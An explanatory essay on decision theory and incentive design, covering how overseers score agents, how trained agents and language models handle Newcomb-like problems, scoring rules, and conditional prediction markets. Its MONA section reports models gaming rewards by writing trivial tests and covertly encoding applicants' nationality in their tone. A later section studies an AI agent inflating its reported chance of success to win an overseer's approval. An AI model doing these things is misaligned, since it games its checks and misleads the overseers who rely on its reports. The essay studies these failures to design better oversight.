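With a weak tip, the overseer judges mainly by the action, while a nearly perfect tip is almost as good as seeing the winnings. In between, the whole system one-boxes if either the agent or the overseer uses EDT. If they share a theory, the whole system follows it however accurate the tip is. Oesterheld therefore advises designers to align the two theories if the overseer will look at both the action and the world.

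The model also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, which is often false in a firm. In the rescue example, suppose the managers can see each project's condition but the overseer can't. The overseer might then score the managers by the old success rates, and managers who want high scores will stop rescuing projects, whichever decision theory they follow. Scoring by causal values fixes this. But in the modified example, where rescues help some projects and harm others, causal scoring would give both actions the same score, so the managers would have no reason to use what they know. Scoring them on actual results would give them a reason to use it.

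The analysis also covers only a single choice, though that choice can be a complete plan. In a sequence of choices, the best plan can differ from the best individual choices, as in the absent-minded driver puzzle. The analysis also uses standard causal diagrams, which can't represent the purely logical link between two copies of one program. Oesterheld expects the results to hold for such copies too but doesn't prove it.

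### Which theory do trained agents follow?

The analysis assumes that the agent follows CDT or EDT. But when designers train an agent by rewarding results, the agent's own theory governs, and those designers usually haven't chosen either theory.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a common type of learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In their environments, rewards depend on both the agent's action and its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Their example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days, picked at random, and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which day it is, so careful driving looks good. But once those drivers learn that all cars of this type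 are careful, they may start cutting in front of them.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x that the agent will take one box, and fills the closed box with that probability. A full closed box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The average rewards are:

- for taking one box: 10x
- for taking both boxes: 10x + 5
- for the policy as a whole: 5 + 5x

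At every value of x, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it takes both more and more often. As x falls to 0, its average reward falls to 5. If it always took one box, it would get 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate by then, the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means every action the learner still takes is the best available, given that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, the only one is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its current favourite can't settle on that policy, so it never settles on any.

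This result depends on what the predictor tracks, so it doesn't show that trained agents follow CDT in general. If the predictor foresees the actual choice with fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomises, this becomes an ordinary learning problem. With a 90% reliable predictor, the learner would average about $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it would learn to take one. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing which action it will draw. They also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of to actions. These learners generally end up with the policy that has the highest evidential value. Taking one box therefore doesn't show that a trained agent follows EDT in general.

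### How language models answer

Large language models may also pick up views about decision theory from their training text. The main test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what follows in such cases, and another 130 ask for the model's own view. Random guessing gets 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% for Claude Fable 5.

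Oesterheld and other researchers found in 2024 that models that reasoned better about these problems were more likely to take one box, as *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts. Models that scored higher on general tests were also more likely to take one box. Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 4.7 and also reported that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT", according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

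That finding is better evidence against CDT than for EDT, because EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to nearly all of the benchmark's questions, as its makers explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. FDT tells agents to choose as if they were setting the output of their own decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that when asked directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. The scoring is also loose, since an answer can count as agreeing with both EDT and CDT, or with neither, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes.

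Informal tests gave similar results. In June 2025, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* found that every model tried would take one box. A reader suggested that the models had learned this partly from LessWrong, an internet forum where one-boxing is popular, since some of them called the predictor "Omega", as its users do. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put the problem to seven newer models, and all of them took one box. Two, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched when the $1 million prize was reduced to $1,001. The post suggests that models which switch were not reasoning from principle, but EDT also recommends switching if the predictor is 99% reliable, as DeepSeek had assumed, because one box is then worth about $991 and both boxes about $1,010. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which is harder to reconcile with EDT.

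Stated views are only indirect evidence of how a model will act. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%, which fits neither theory. Some models also cooperated when the similarity score was random noise, or when they were told only that a score existed, so they may have been reacting to the mention of similarity more than weighing evidence. However, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves, which suggests that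 they responded to the correlation rather than to shared identity.

Further training can change these leanings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got nothing. When only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The experimenters drew 16 answers at a time, graded each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07, so training favours defection. This continues until all 16 defect and score 0, down from the mixed group's average of 0.5. The grading holds the other answers fixed, as a causal agent would, even though training will change them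 all.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about the model's own views, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The experimenters stress that they designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and that commercial training is very unlikely to use games like this one. But the experiment shows that a method of grading can shift a model's stated decision theory even if no one intends it to.

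### Rewarding results or approving plans

Designers who don't want to depend on the agent's decision theory can have the overseer score each action before seeing any results. Paul Christiano proposed such approval-directed agents in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This spares the designers from settling in advance on a decision theory that the agent might be unable to correct later. Oesterheld's result supports this, provided that Hugh judges only the action. But Arbital also suggests giving Hugh "the benefit of hindsight". If that includes seeing how things turned out, Arthur's own decision theory matters again.

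Hugh also has to choose his rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so he drives. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect how good or bad each outcome is, with 1 for crossing safely, 0 for stopping and −1,000 for a collapse, driving has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur stops.

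*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method based on a similar idea. The method is meant to address reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it. This method rewards each action only for its immediate score, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

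In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer checked whether each test was correct but not whether the tests were thorough. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.8, and that the program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. The alternative method judges the tests by their own reward, which is 0.8 either way, so it gives the model no reason to prefer trivial ones. In the actual experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write overly simple tests and earned high rewards for bad programs. The agent trained by the alternative method earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, judged by tests it had never seen.

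Another experiment shows why the timing of the overseer's approval matters. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. It did not learn to do this when approval was given in advance. But when the researchers based the approval on a loan decision that a separate, fixed model made from the rewritten text, the hints came back, even though the agent was still optimising only one step at a time.

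Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that advance approval does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It would also probably rule out moves like the one the program AlphaGo played in 2016 that surprised expert Go players, because an overseer would not have approved a move whose value nobody could see.

In 2025 work that Farquhar and colleagues discuss, Liang and colleagues address flattery in the opposite way, by showing overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. This can expose advice that sounds good and turns out badly, but it also rewards an agent for influencing what the overseer will see. Farquhar and colleagues think advance approval, combined with other checks on individual steps, will be safer for systems whose plans people can't follow. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended closer monitoring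 instead.

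## Can experts be paid to forecast every option honestly?

The adviser in the rescue example was honest, and the firm went wrong because it asked for the wrong figures. Now suppose an expert knows what each option would cause. The firm still has to get the expert to reveal it, and the obvious method is to pay for accuracy. This works well for weather forecasts, but less well when the firm uses the forecasts to choose an option, because it then sees only that option's result and can't check the other forecasts.

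### Paying for one forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets an expert's pay based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if experts maximise their expected pay by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers their expected pay. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat fee of $5 is proper but gives experts no reason to be accurate.

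A common strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. When there are two possible outcomes and the expert gave probability p to the one that occurred, the score is 2p − p² − (1 − p)². Suppose an expert believes that a project will succeed with probability q but reports p. The expected score works out as:

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. An expert who believes 0.7 therefore expects 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.50 for reporting 0.9.

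The other terms, q² + (1 − q)², equal 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a certainty, so honest experts earn more from predictable events. This is harmless if the expert can't influence which event the firm asks about.

When several experts forecast in turn, the firm can pay each one the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous forecast. An expert who forecasts only once still expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, because they can't change the previous forecast. An expert who moves the forecast from p to their belief q expects to earn 2(p − q)².

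### The solar and wind example

Chen and colleagues imagine a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecasts make likelier to return a profit. The company pays for forecasts about the option it chooses and cancels all payments for the other. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this arrangement in 1999. The last expert to forecast sees the following:

| | Current forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
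|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

An honest expert lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, so the company invests in wind. The expert earns 0 because they haven't improved the wind forecast. But the expert could correct the solar forecast and falsely claim that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. The lie about wind doesn't reduce the expert's pay because nobody will find out how wind would have done. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

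The expert's figure of 2/5 is the causal value of choosing wind, and the expert would give the same figure whatever led the company to choose it, so there is no confounding here. Unlike the rescue adviser, this expert has the right figures and gains by hiding one of them. A procedure can suffer from both confounding and dishonest reporting, and paying for honesty doesn't remove the confounding.

### Why a better formula isn't enough

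Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every option if the forecasts fully determine the choice. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company won't take, any given report earns both the same expected pay. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

The company might settle for choosing the best option and getting an honest forecast for that one alone. Othman and Sandholm proved that even this is impossible with a *symmetric* scoring rule, which pays as much for correctly forecasting a failure as for correctly forecasting a success, if the company always picks the option that looks best. In their example, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert expects a score of 0.5.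 If the expert claims that the better option has only a 0.2 chance, the company takes the worse one and the expert expects 0.625, because the worse option's result is easier to predict.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a similar example from traffic. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send all the drivers to Route B, and get a good score for an accurate forecast of Route B. More broadly, they prove that if nothing is known about how the forecasts influence the choice, an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee honesty even about the option that people end up taking. Any honest report might lead to an option that is hard to predict, in which case the forecaster does better by misreporting every option. This can happen even if every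 option has some chance of being chosen.

### Testing every option

Chen and colleagues solve the problem with two changes. The company gives every option a positive probability, and it divides the score for the option it takes by the probability it gave that option. Let R(a) be the probability of option a and S(a) the expected score for its forecast. The expert's expected pay is then:

the sum over all a of R(a) × S(a) / R(a) = the sum over all a of S(a)

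The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same pay as if the company had tried every option and scored every forecast, and gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked. But they will prepare equally for all of them if every question has some chance of being marked and the assistant gives more weight to a question that was unlikely to be marked.

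Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It must multiply the score by 20 when it takes the less likely option, and by about 1.05 when it takes the favourite. In the solar and wind example, the expert's expected pay is:

| Company's method | Honest report | Calling wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the favourite | 0 | 0.22 |
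| Takes the other option 5% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Takes the other option 5% of the time, scores divided by probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Randomising alone barely reduces the temptation, because the company rarely tests the false forecast. With the 20-fold score, the lie about wind costs the expert 0.32 on average, and the expert earns 2/9 for the correction to solar whichever option the company favours. (The random choice would also remove confounding, as it did for the rescue adviser.)

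This method requires the company to sometimes choose the worse option. Here, taking solar 5% of the time lowers the chance of a profit by only a third of a percentage point, but the risk would be far too high if the worse option could bankrupt the company. The company can make the probability of taking it as small as it likes, but the payments then become extreme. Suppose each point of score is worth $9,000. The honest expert expects $2,000, but gets nothing 95% of the time and otherwise wins or loses $120,000. If the company takes solar only 1% of the time, the expert still expects $2,000, but wins or loses $600,000 when it does.

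Few people are indifferent to gambles like that. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the classic theory of scoring rules assumes experts are indifferent to risk, and that other researchers have studied how experts' attitudes to risk distort their reports. In this example, a cautious expert could reduce the gamble by moving the solar forecast only part of the way from 2/3 to 1/3. The company faces large losses too. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposes an insurance scheme that passes the organiser's risk to a third party, but this doesn't make the expert's pay steadier.

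Experts may also doubt that the company will keep its promise. Once the forecasts are in, the company knows that wind is better, so if the draw selects solar, it would rather draw again. Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible", and experts who don't believe it have the same reason to lie as before. Chen and colleagues also find that the company can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts and give terrible options a tiny chance, as long as the experts trust it to give every option some chance and to scale the scores to match. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad option with any probability, however small, or that they know exactly how likely they are to take each option. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way would take enormous amounts of data if some of the probabilities were tiny.

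Boeken and colleagues offer another method for a company that makes the same kind of decision many times. They start from a version of the quadratic score that charges the expert (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true probability is p, the average charge is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first part is the expert's error. The second part measures how unpredictable the option is, and an expert can reduce it by steering the company toward more predictable options. Their formula estimates the first part alone, using as few as two results for each option the company takes. An honest expert then expects a charge of zero, however unpredictable the option. This removes the gain from calling wind hopeless, but if the company never tries wind, the expert is charged nothing for the lie.

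### Paying for a recommendation

For a company that doesn't want to randomise, Chen and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of offering one expert a percentage of the profit and asking which option to take. The expert wants the profit to be as high as possible, and the company can follow the recommendation every time.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much more an expert would reveal if the company always followed the recommendation. Paying for an accurate forecast of the recommended option can lead the expert to recommend a much worse option. Suppose the best option will bring in 0, 1, 2 or 3 million dollars with equal probability, and another will certainly bring in nothing. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the first option and 1 for the second. The expert will recommend the option that makes no money, because its outcome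 is predictable.

They prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, the company can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected utility, which here means expected profit. It can't also pay for an honest account of how much the profit might vary. Roughly, this is because a scheme that paid more for one of two equally profitable options, perhaps because its results were steadier, would still pay more for that option if it became very slightly less profitable. The expert would then recommend the less profitable option.

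Every scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the company makes a profit and 0 otherwise. The expert recommends an option, states its chance of a profit as m, and receives m shares for a total price of m²/2. If the true chance is q, the expert expects to gain mq − m²/2, which is greatest when m equals q. The greatest expected gain is therefore q²/2, which is 0.08 for wind and about 0.06 for solar, so the expert recommends wind and reports 2/5. Each additional fraction of a share costs more than the last, so the point where the expert stops buying shows what they think a share is worth. The expected gain rises with the chance of a profit, whereas the quadratic score rises with certainty of either outcome.

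Boeken and colleagues show that the company can learn more if it knows that no two options are nearly equal. Suppose the chances of a profit for wind and solar are known to differ by more than 0.05. The company can pay the expert 1 for a profit, plus an accuracy bonus that never exceeds 0.05. The bonus is too small to make up for recommending the worse option, but it still gives the expert a reason to forecast honestly after recommending the better one. If the company is wrong about the gap, the bonus could lead the expert to recommend a slightly worse but more predictable option.

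Shares are harder to use with several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, unless the experts' information is limited in some special way, the company can't let any of them profit when the project does badly, because an expert who had bet against the project would want the company to choose the worst option. The company also generally can't pay experts according to how much their reports change its mind, though paying this way is an attractive feature of ordinary prediction markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's number of shares in advance, according to how valuable that expert's information is likely to be.

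Selling shares also requires the company to put a number on every outcome. That is easy for profits, but Hudson points out that it can be very difficult in general, and that some outcomes might change what the decision maker values or their ability to report it honestly. Hudson sees this as a reason to keep looking for symmetric scoring rules, which don't require anyone to rank the outcomes.

### Experts who care about the choice

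So far the experts have cared only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who also cares what the decision maker does. In his example, a mayor must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to lie, even though the booking doesn't affect the weather and the mayor can check the forecast whatever she decides.

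Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.5. The forecaster believes it is 0.4, and a booking is worth 0.1 to the forecaster on the same scale as the quadratic score. Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected score by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 but gains the forecaster 0.1 from the booking, so the forecaster exaggerates. Boutilier's solution is to subtract the expert's private benefit from the payment. If the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever she books the hall, the forecaster no longer gains from a booking and reports honestly.

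The forecaster might then refuse to take part, especially if the mayor seems likely to book the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor may have to add a payment as large as the forecaster's whole stake in the decision. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small.

The mayor also has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster, but a rough idea is often enough. If she knows only that it is worth between 0.09 and 0.11 and deducts 0.10, a temptation of at most 0.01 remains. Shifting the forecast by more than about 0.07 would cost the forecaster more than 0.01, so the forecaster will mislead her only when their true belief is within about 0.07 of her threshold, where she has little to lose from the wrong choice.

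Sometimes a decision maker can't deduct anything. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A fixed scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and an overseer uses the same report to decide whether the agent may act. In the paper's example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success. An agent that believes the chance is p but reports r loses (r − p)² in score, and approval is worth 0.09 to it. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes its chance is between 0.1 and 0.4 will report 0.4 to get approval.

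Lovén and Tarkoma solve this by raising the bar to 0.7. An agent that believes 0.4 would lose 0.3² = 0.09 by claiming 0.7, which is exactly what approval is worth. Agents with better chances will claim at least 0.7 and those with worse chances won't, so the overseer approves exactly the right ones. Agents whose beliefs fall between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, which would mislead anyone else who believed the reports. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that some dishonesty is unavoidable under any approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly. Their method fails if approval is worth more than 0.36, because an agent that believed 0.4 would then gain even by claiming to be certain, and no bar would separate good actions from bad.

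### Forecasting something other than the result

Experts can't gain by steering the company if their pay doesn't depend on what it chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem doesn't rule out such pay. The company can strictly reward an honest forecast of any private evidence it will see before it acts, since its choice can't affect that evidence.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, base a scheme on such forecasts. A company is choosing between two product lines and has some evidence of its own, perhaps from a small survey. It asks the experts to forecast what this evidence shows and scores those forecasts against it. The company then works out from the forecasts which product is likelier to succeed, and can choose that product every time.

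Suppose a product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and everyone's evidence points the right way two thirds of the time. An expert with a favourable result puts the chance of success at 2/3, and so should put the chance that the company's result is also favourable at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. An expert with an unfavourable result should say 4/9, so the company can work out from an honest answer which result the expert has. But the incentive to be honest is weak, because an expert who gives the other answer loses only 2 × (1/9)², or about 0.02. If the company could instead score forecasts of the product's success, an expert who lied in the same way would lose 2 × (1/3)², nine times as much.

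Wang and Pfeiffer tested the scheme in a simulation in which three learning programs acted as the experts and another program as the company. After about five million rounds, the company's choices were as good as those of a statistical model given all the evidence directly. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a similar simulation they had run earlier, with randomised choices.

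If the company has no evidence of its own, it can give one expert a share of the profit in return for that expert's evidence, and ask the others to forecast it. In either version, the experts must not find out the evidence they are asked to forecast, or they can just repeat it, like Prendergast's yes men. An expert also has no reason to reveal knowledge that matters for the product but is unrelated to the company's evidence.

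### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps the ordinary question and lets the company choose the best option every time, but it needs at least two forecasters. Each earns their own score minus the other's. If one of them steers the company towards a more predictable option, both scores rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. The company acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. If both are honest, it picks wind and each earns 0. If one says wind has no chance, the company still believes the other and picks wind, and the liar loses 0.32. If both say wind has no chance, the company picks solar and each earns 0, but either could then gain 0.32 by telling the truth about wind. Exaggerating solar's chances doesn't help either, because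 the company would invest in solar and expose the exaggeration.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own) the company picks its preferred option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the options the company passes over, but they may lose nothing by telling small lies about them. If the company wants strict honesty about some of those options, it can choose at random among the ones it finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the company to risk a disastrous option.

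Hudson also tried the idea on small neural networks. Each decision had eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker favoured the actions that looked best in the forecasts. Training took into account how each forecast affected the choice, so the models could learn to steer the decision maker. Models trained on ordinary scores did so. Their forecasts became very accurate for the action taken, but their forecasts across all the actions improved at first and then got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early on. With zero-sum scores, the forecasts for all the actions became more accurate and the decision maker's results kept improving.

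In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and further than ordinary training that no longer rewarded steering.

The proofs assume that forecasters have the same information, which is seldom true of human experts. Suppose one forecaster knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and the other sincerely believes it is 2/3. A company that acts on the more favourable forecast invests in solar. The better-informed forecaster then expects to win 2/9, the same as the dishonest expert in the original example, and would lose that income if the company switched to wind. Hudson's two slightly different forecasts came from one model, so they are only a limited test of this case. Hudson names the assumption of shared information as the main theoretical gap still to close.

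## Do conditional prediction markets pick the option that works best?

A firm that doesn't know which experts to pay can take bets from anyone. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70¢ means the traders together put the event's chance at about 70%. Anyone with reason to think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

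A *conditional* market refunds its trades if its condition isn't met. Suppose a board is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. It opens one market on whether the company will make a profit if she goes, and another on whether it will make a profit if she stays. Once the board decides, it cancels every trade in the market for the option it rejected and returns the money. Trades in the other market stand, and pay out depending on whether the company makes a profit.

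Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that in 1999 he proposed using such prices to guide decisions, and that he soon called the idea's use in government *futarchy*. Under futarchy, people agree on a measure of national welfare, and the government adopts a policy if the markets expect higher welfare with it than without it. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*, Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026) discuss using these markets to guide companies, governments and even individuals.

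Traders get refunds unless the organisation takes the option, so they forecast how things turn out in the cases where it does, which is the evidential value. In the rescue example, traders who can't see a project's condition, and who expect managers to decide as they always have, should pay 50¢ for success with a rescue and 70¢ for success without one. Even if they all know that rescues help, a trader who paid the causal value of 65¢ for the rescue contract would lose 15¢ on average.

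### How the objection developed

Hanson described the problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, where he called it decision selection bias and related it to Newcomb's problem. If traders think the decision makers will use information that the traders lack, prices can contradict what the traders believe about the options.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates this with a chief executive whom the board may keep or dump. A simplified version needs only two situations, which traders consider equally likely:

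| | Share price if dumped | Share price if kept | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 100 | 70 | Dumps her |
| Situation 2 | 110 | 120 | Keeps her |
| Average | 105 | 95 | |
| Conditional price | 100 | 120 | |

On the traders' information, dumping her is better by 10. But they expect the board to know which situation it is in, so they price "dumped" at 100 and "kept" at 120. These prices do no harm if the board ignores them and uses its own knowledge, as the traders expect, but they mislead the board if it follows them instead. Hanson designed this example as a worst case, and he finds that the market's advice is correct under most other assumptions about how the two share prices are related.

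In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), Anders_H showed that the bias doesn't require traders to know less than anyone else. In this example, the United States is choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea, whose leader may lose power. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
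| Leader overthrown | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

Changing the winner would change nothing else, so the risk of an attack is 2/7 whoever wins. But an attack follows in one of the three states of the world where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. Market prices therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, even though every trader knows that the election doesn't affect the risk.

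Oesterheld concluded in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent guided by the market would take one box.

The blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compared conditional markets to observational studies. A treaty to cut emissions might do nothing, but if voters demand it once emissions have risen, its passage is a sign of high emissions. Betting on events after the decision removes this reverse causation, but not confounders. A billionaire who hates a chief executive might fire him and then ruin the company out of spite. Traders would therefore expect a firing to be followed by a low share price, even if they thought the executive was terrible.

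Anders_H's proposed solution was to promise that the prices alone would determine the choice, so that nothing could influence the decision except through the prices. Anders_H thought this would work in theory but wanted someone with more expertise to check it.

Dynomight doubted that conditional markets pick the best option, because traders may not correct a wrong price. Suppose readers bet on whether a website's owner will reinstate a banned commenter. The owner considers the case only if the price ends above 25¢, and otherwise refunds the bets. The price is now 30¢, but you think the true chance is 20%. If you bet against reinstatement and your estimate is right, the price will probably fall below 25¢ and you will get a refund instead of a profit, but if your estimate is wrong, the bet will probably stand and you will lose. You therefore have little reason to bet, and the price stays too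 high.

### The two coins

In 2025 the blogger illustrated the doubt with a sharper example. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, and when the markets close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other market get their money back.

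The causal values are 60¢ for A and 59¢ for B. But a trader who expects other people to find out which way B always lands before the market closes will pay almost $1 for B's contract. If B always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the organiser will flip B and the contract will pay out. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, in which everyone learned B's true nature 24 hours before the close. Hanson quotes the blogger's account of the results. Before the announcement, traders bid B far above A, although they all knew that A had the better chance of heads. By the close, the prices matched the effects.

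An organiser who waited for those closing prices would have had an 84% chance of heads. There is a 59% chance that B is the good coin, which always lands heads, and otherwise the organiser flips A, so the overall chance is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.84. Acting on the earlier prices is dangerous. With these numbers, flipping B too soon lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point compared with flipping A. But if B had just a 30% chance of being the good coin, its early price would still be close to $1, and an organiser who trusted that price would halve the chance of heads.

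No payout formula can fix this as long as traders get refunds when the final price is too low. Suppose the organiser flips a coin only if the final price is above 50¢. Two traders each think there is a 50% chance of that, and that the coin would then land heads 80% of the time. For the other half of cases, one thinks the coin would have a 40% chance of landing heads and the other thinks it would have none, so their overall estimates are 60% and 40%. But bets are refunded in those cases, so both traders will pay the same price under any payout formula. Othman and Sandholm use two experts to make a similar argument about scoring rules.

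This proves that one price can't always equal a trader's estimate of the option's effect. But a futarchy only needs the best option to get the highest price, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson accepts that traders will overprice B and that acting on such prices would be a mistake. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, information then comes out, and someone after that uses the information to decide. He advises avoiding this sequence.

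His model of Bailey's market lets the final choice go wrong at some rate. If the organiser flips the wrong coin 5% of the time after the announcement, the early price of B works out as:

(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 0.96

If the final choice were no better than a guess, B's price would be its causal value, 59¢. B trades at a premium because the decision will depend on news that the traders haven't heard yet.

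The blogger had also designed a version in which the bias lasts until the close. Every day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once, and on a 2, everyone learns what B is. Otherwise, nothing happens. The news and the close are equally likely to come first, so by the same kind of calculation B should trade at about 74¢ the whole time. Half the time, the market closes at that price and the organiser flips the slightly worse coin.

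One of several remedies Hanson proposes is to allow trading by people who have the decision makers' information. In the rescue example, managers who know that a project is in trouble would move the prices to about 40¢ with a rescue and 30¢ without one, and the firm would then rescue the project.

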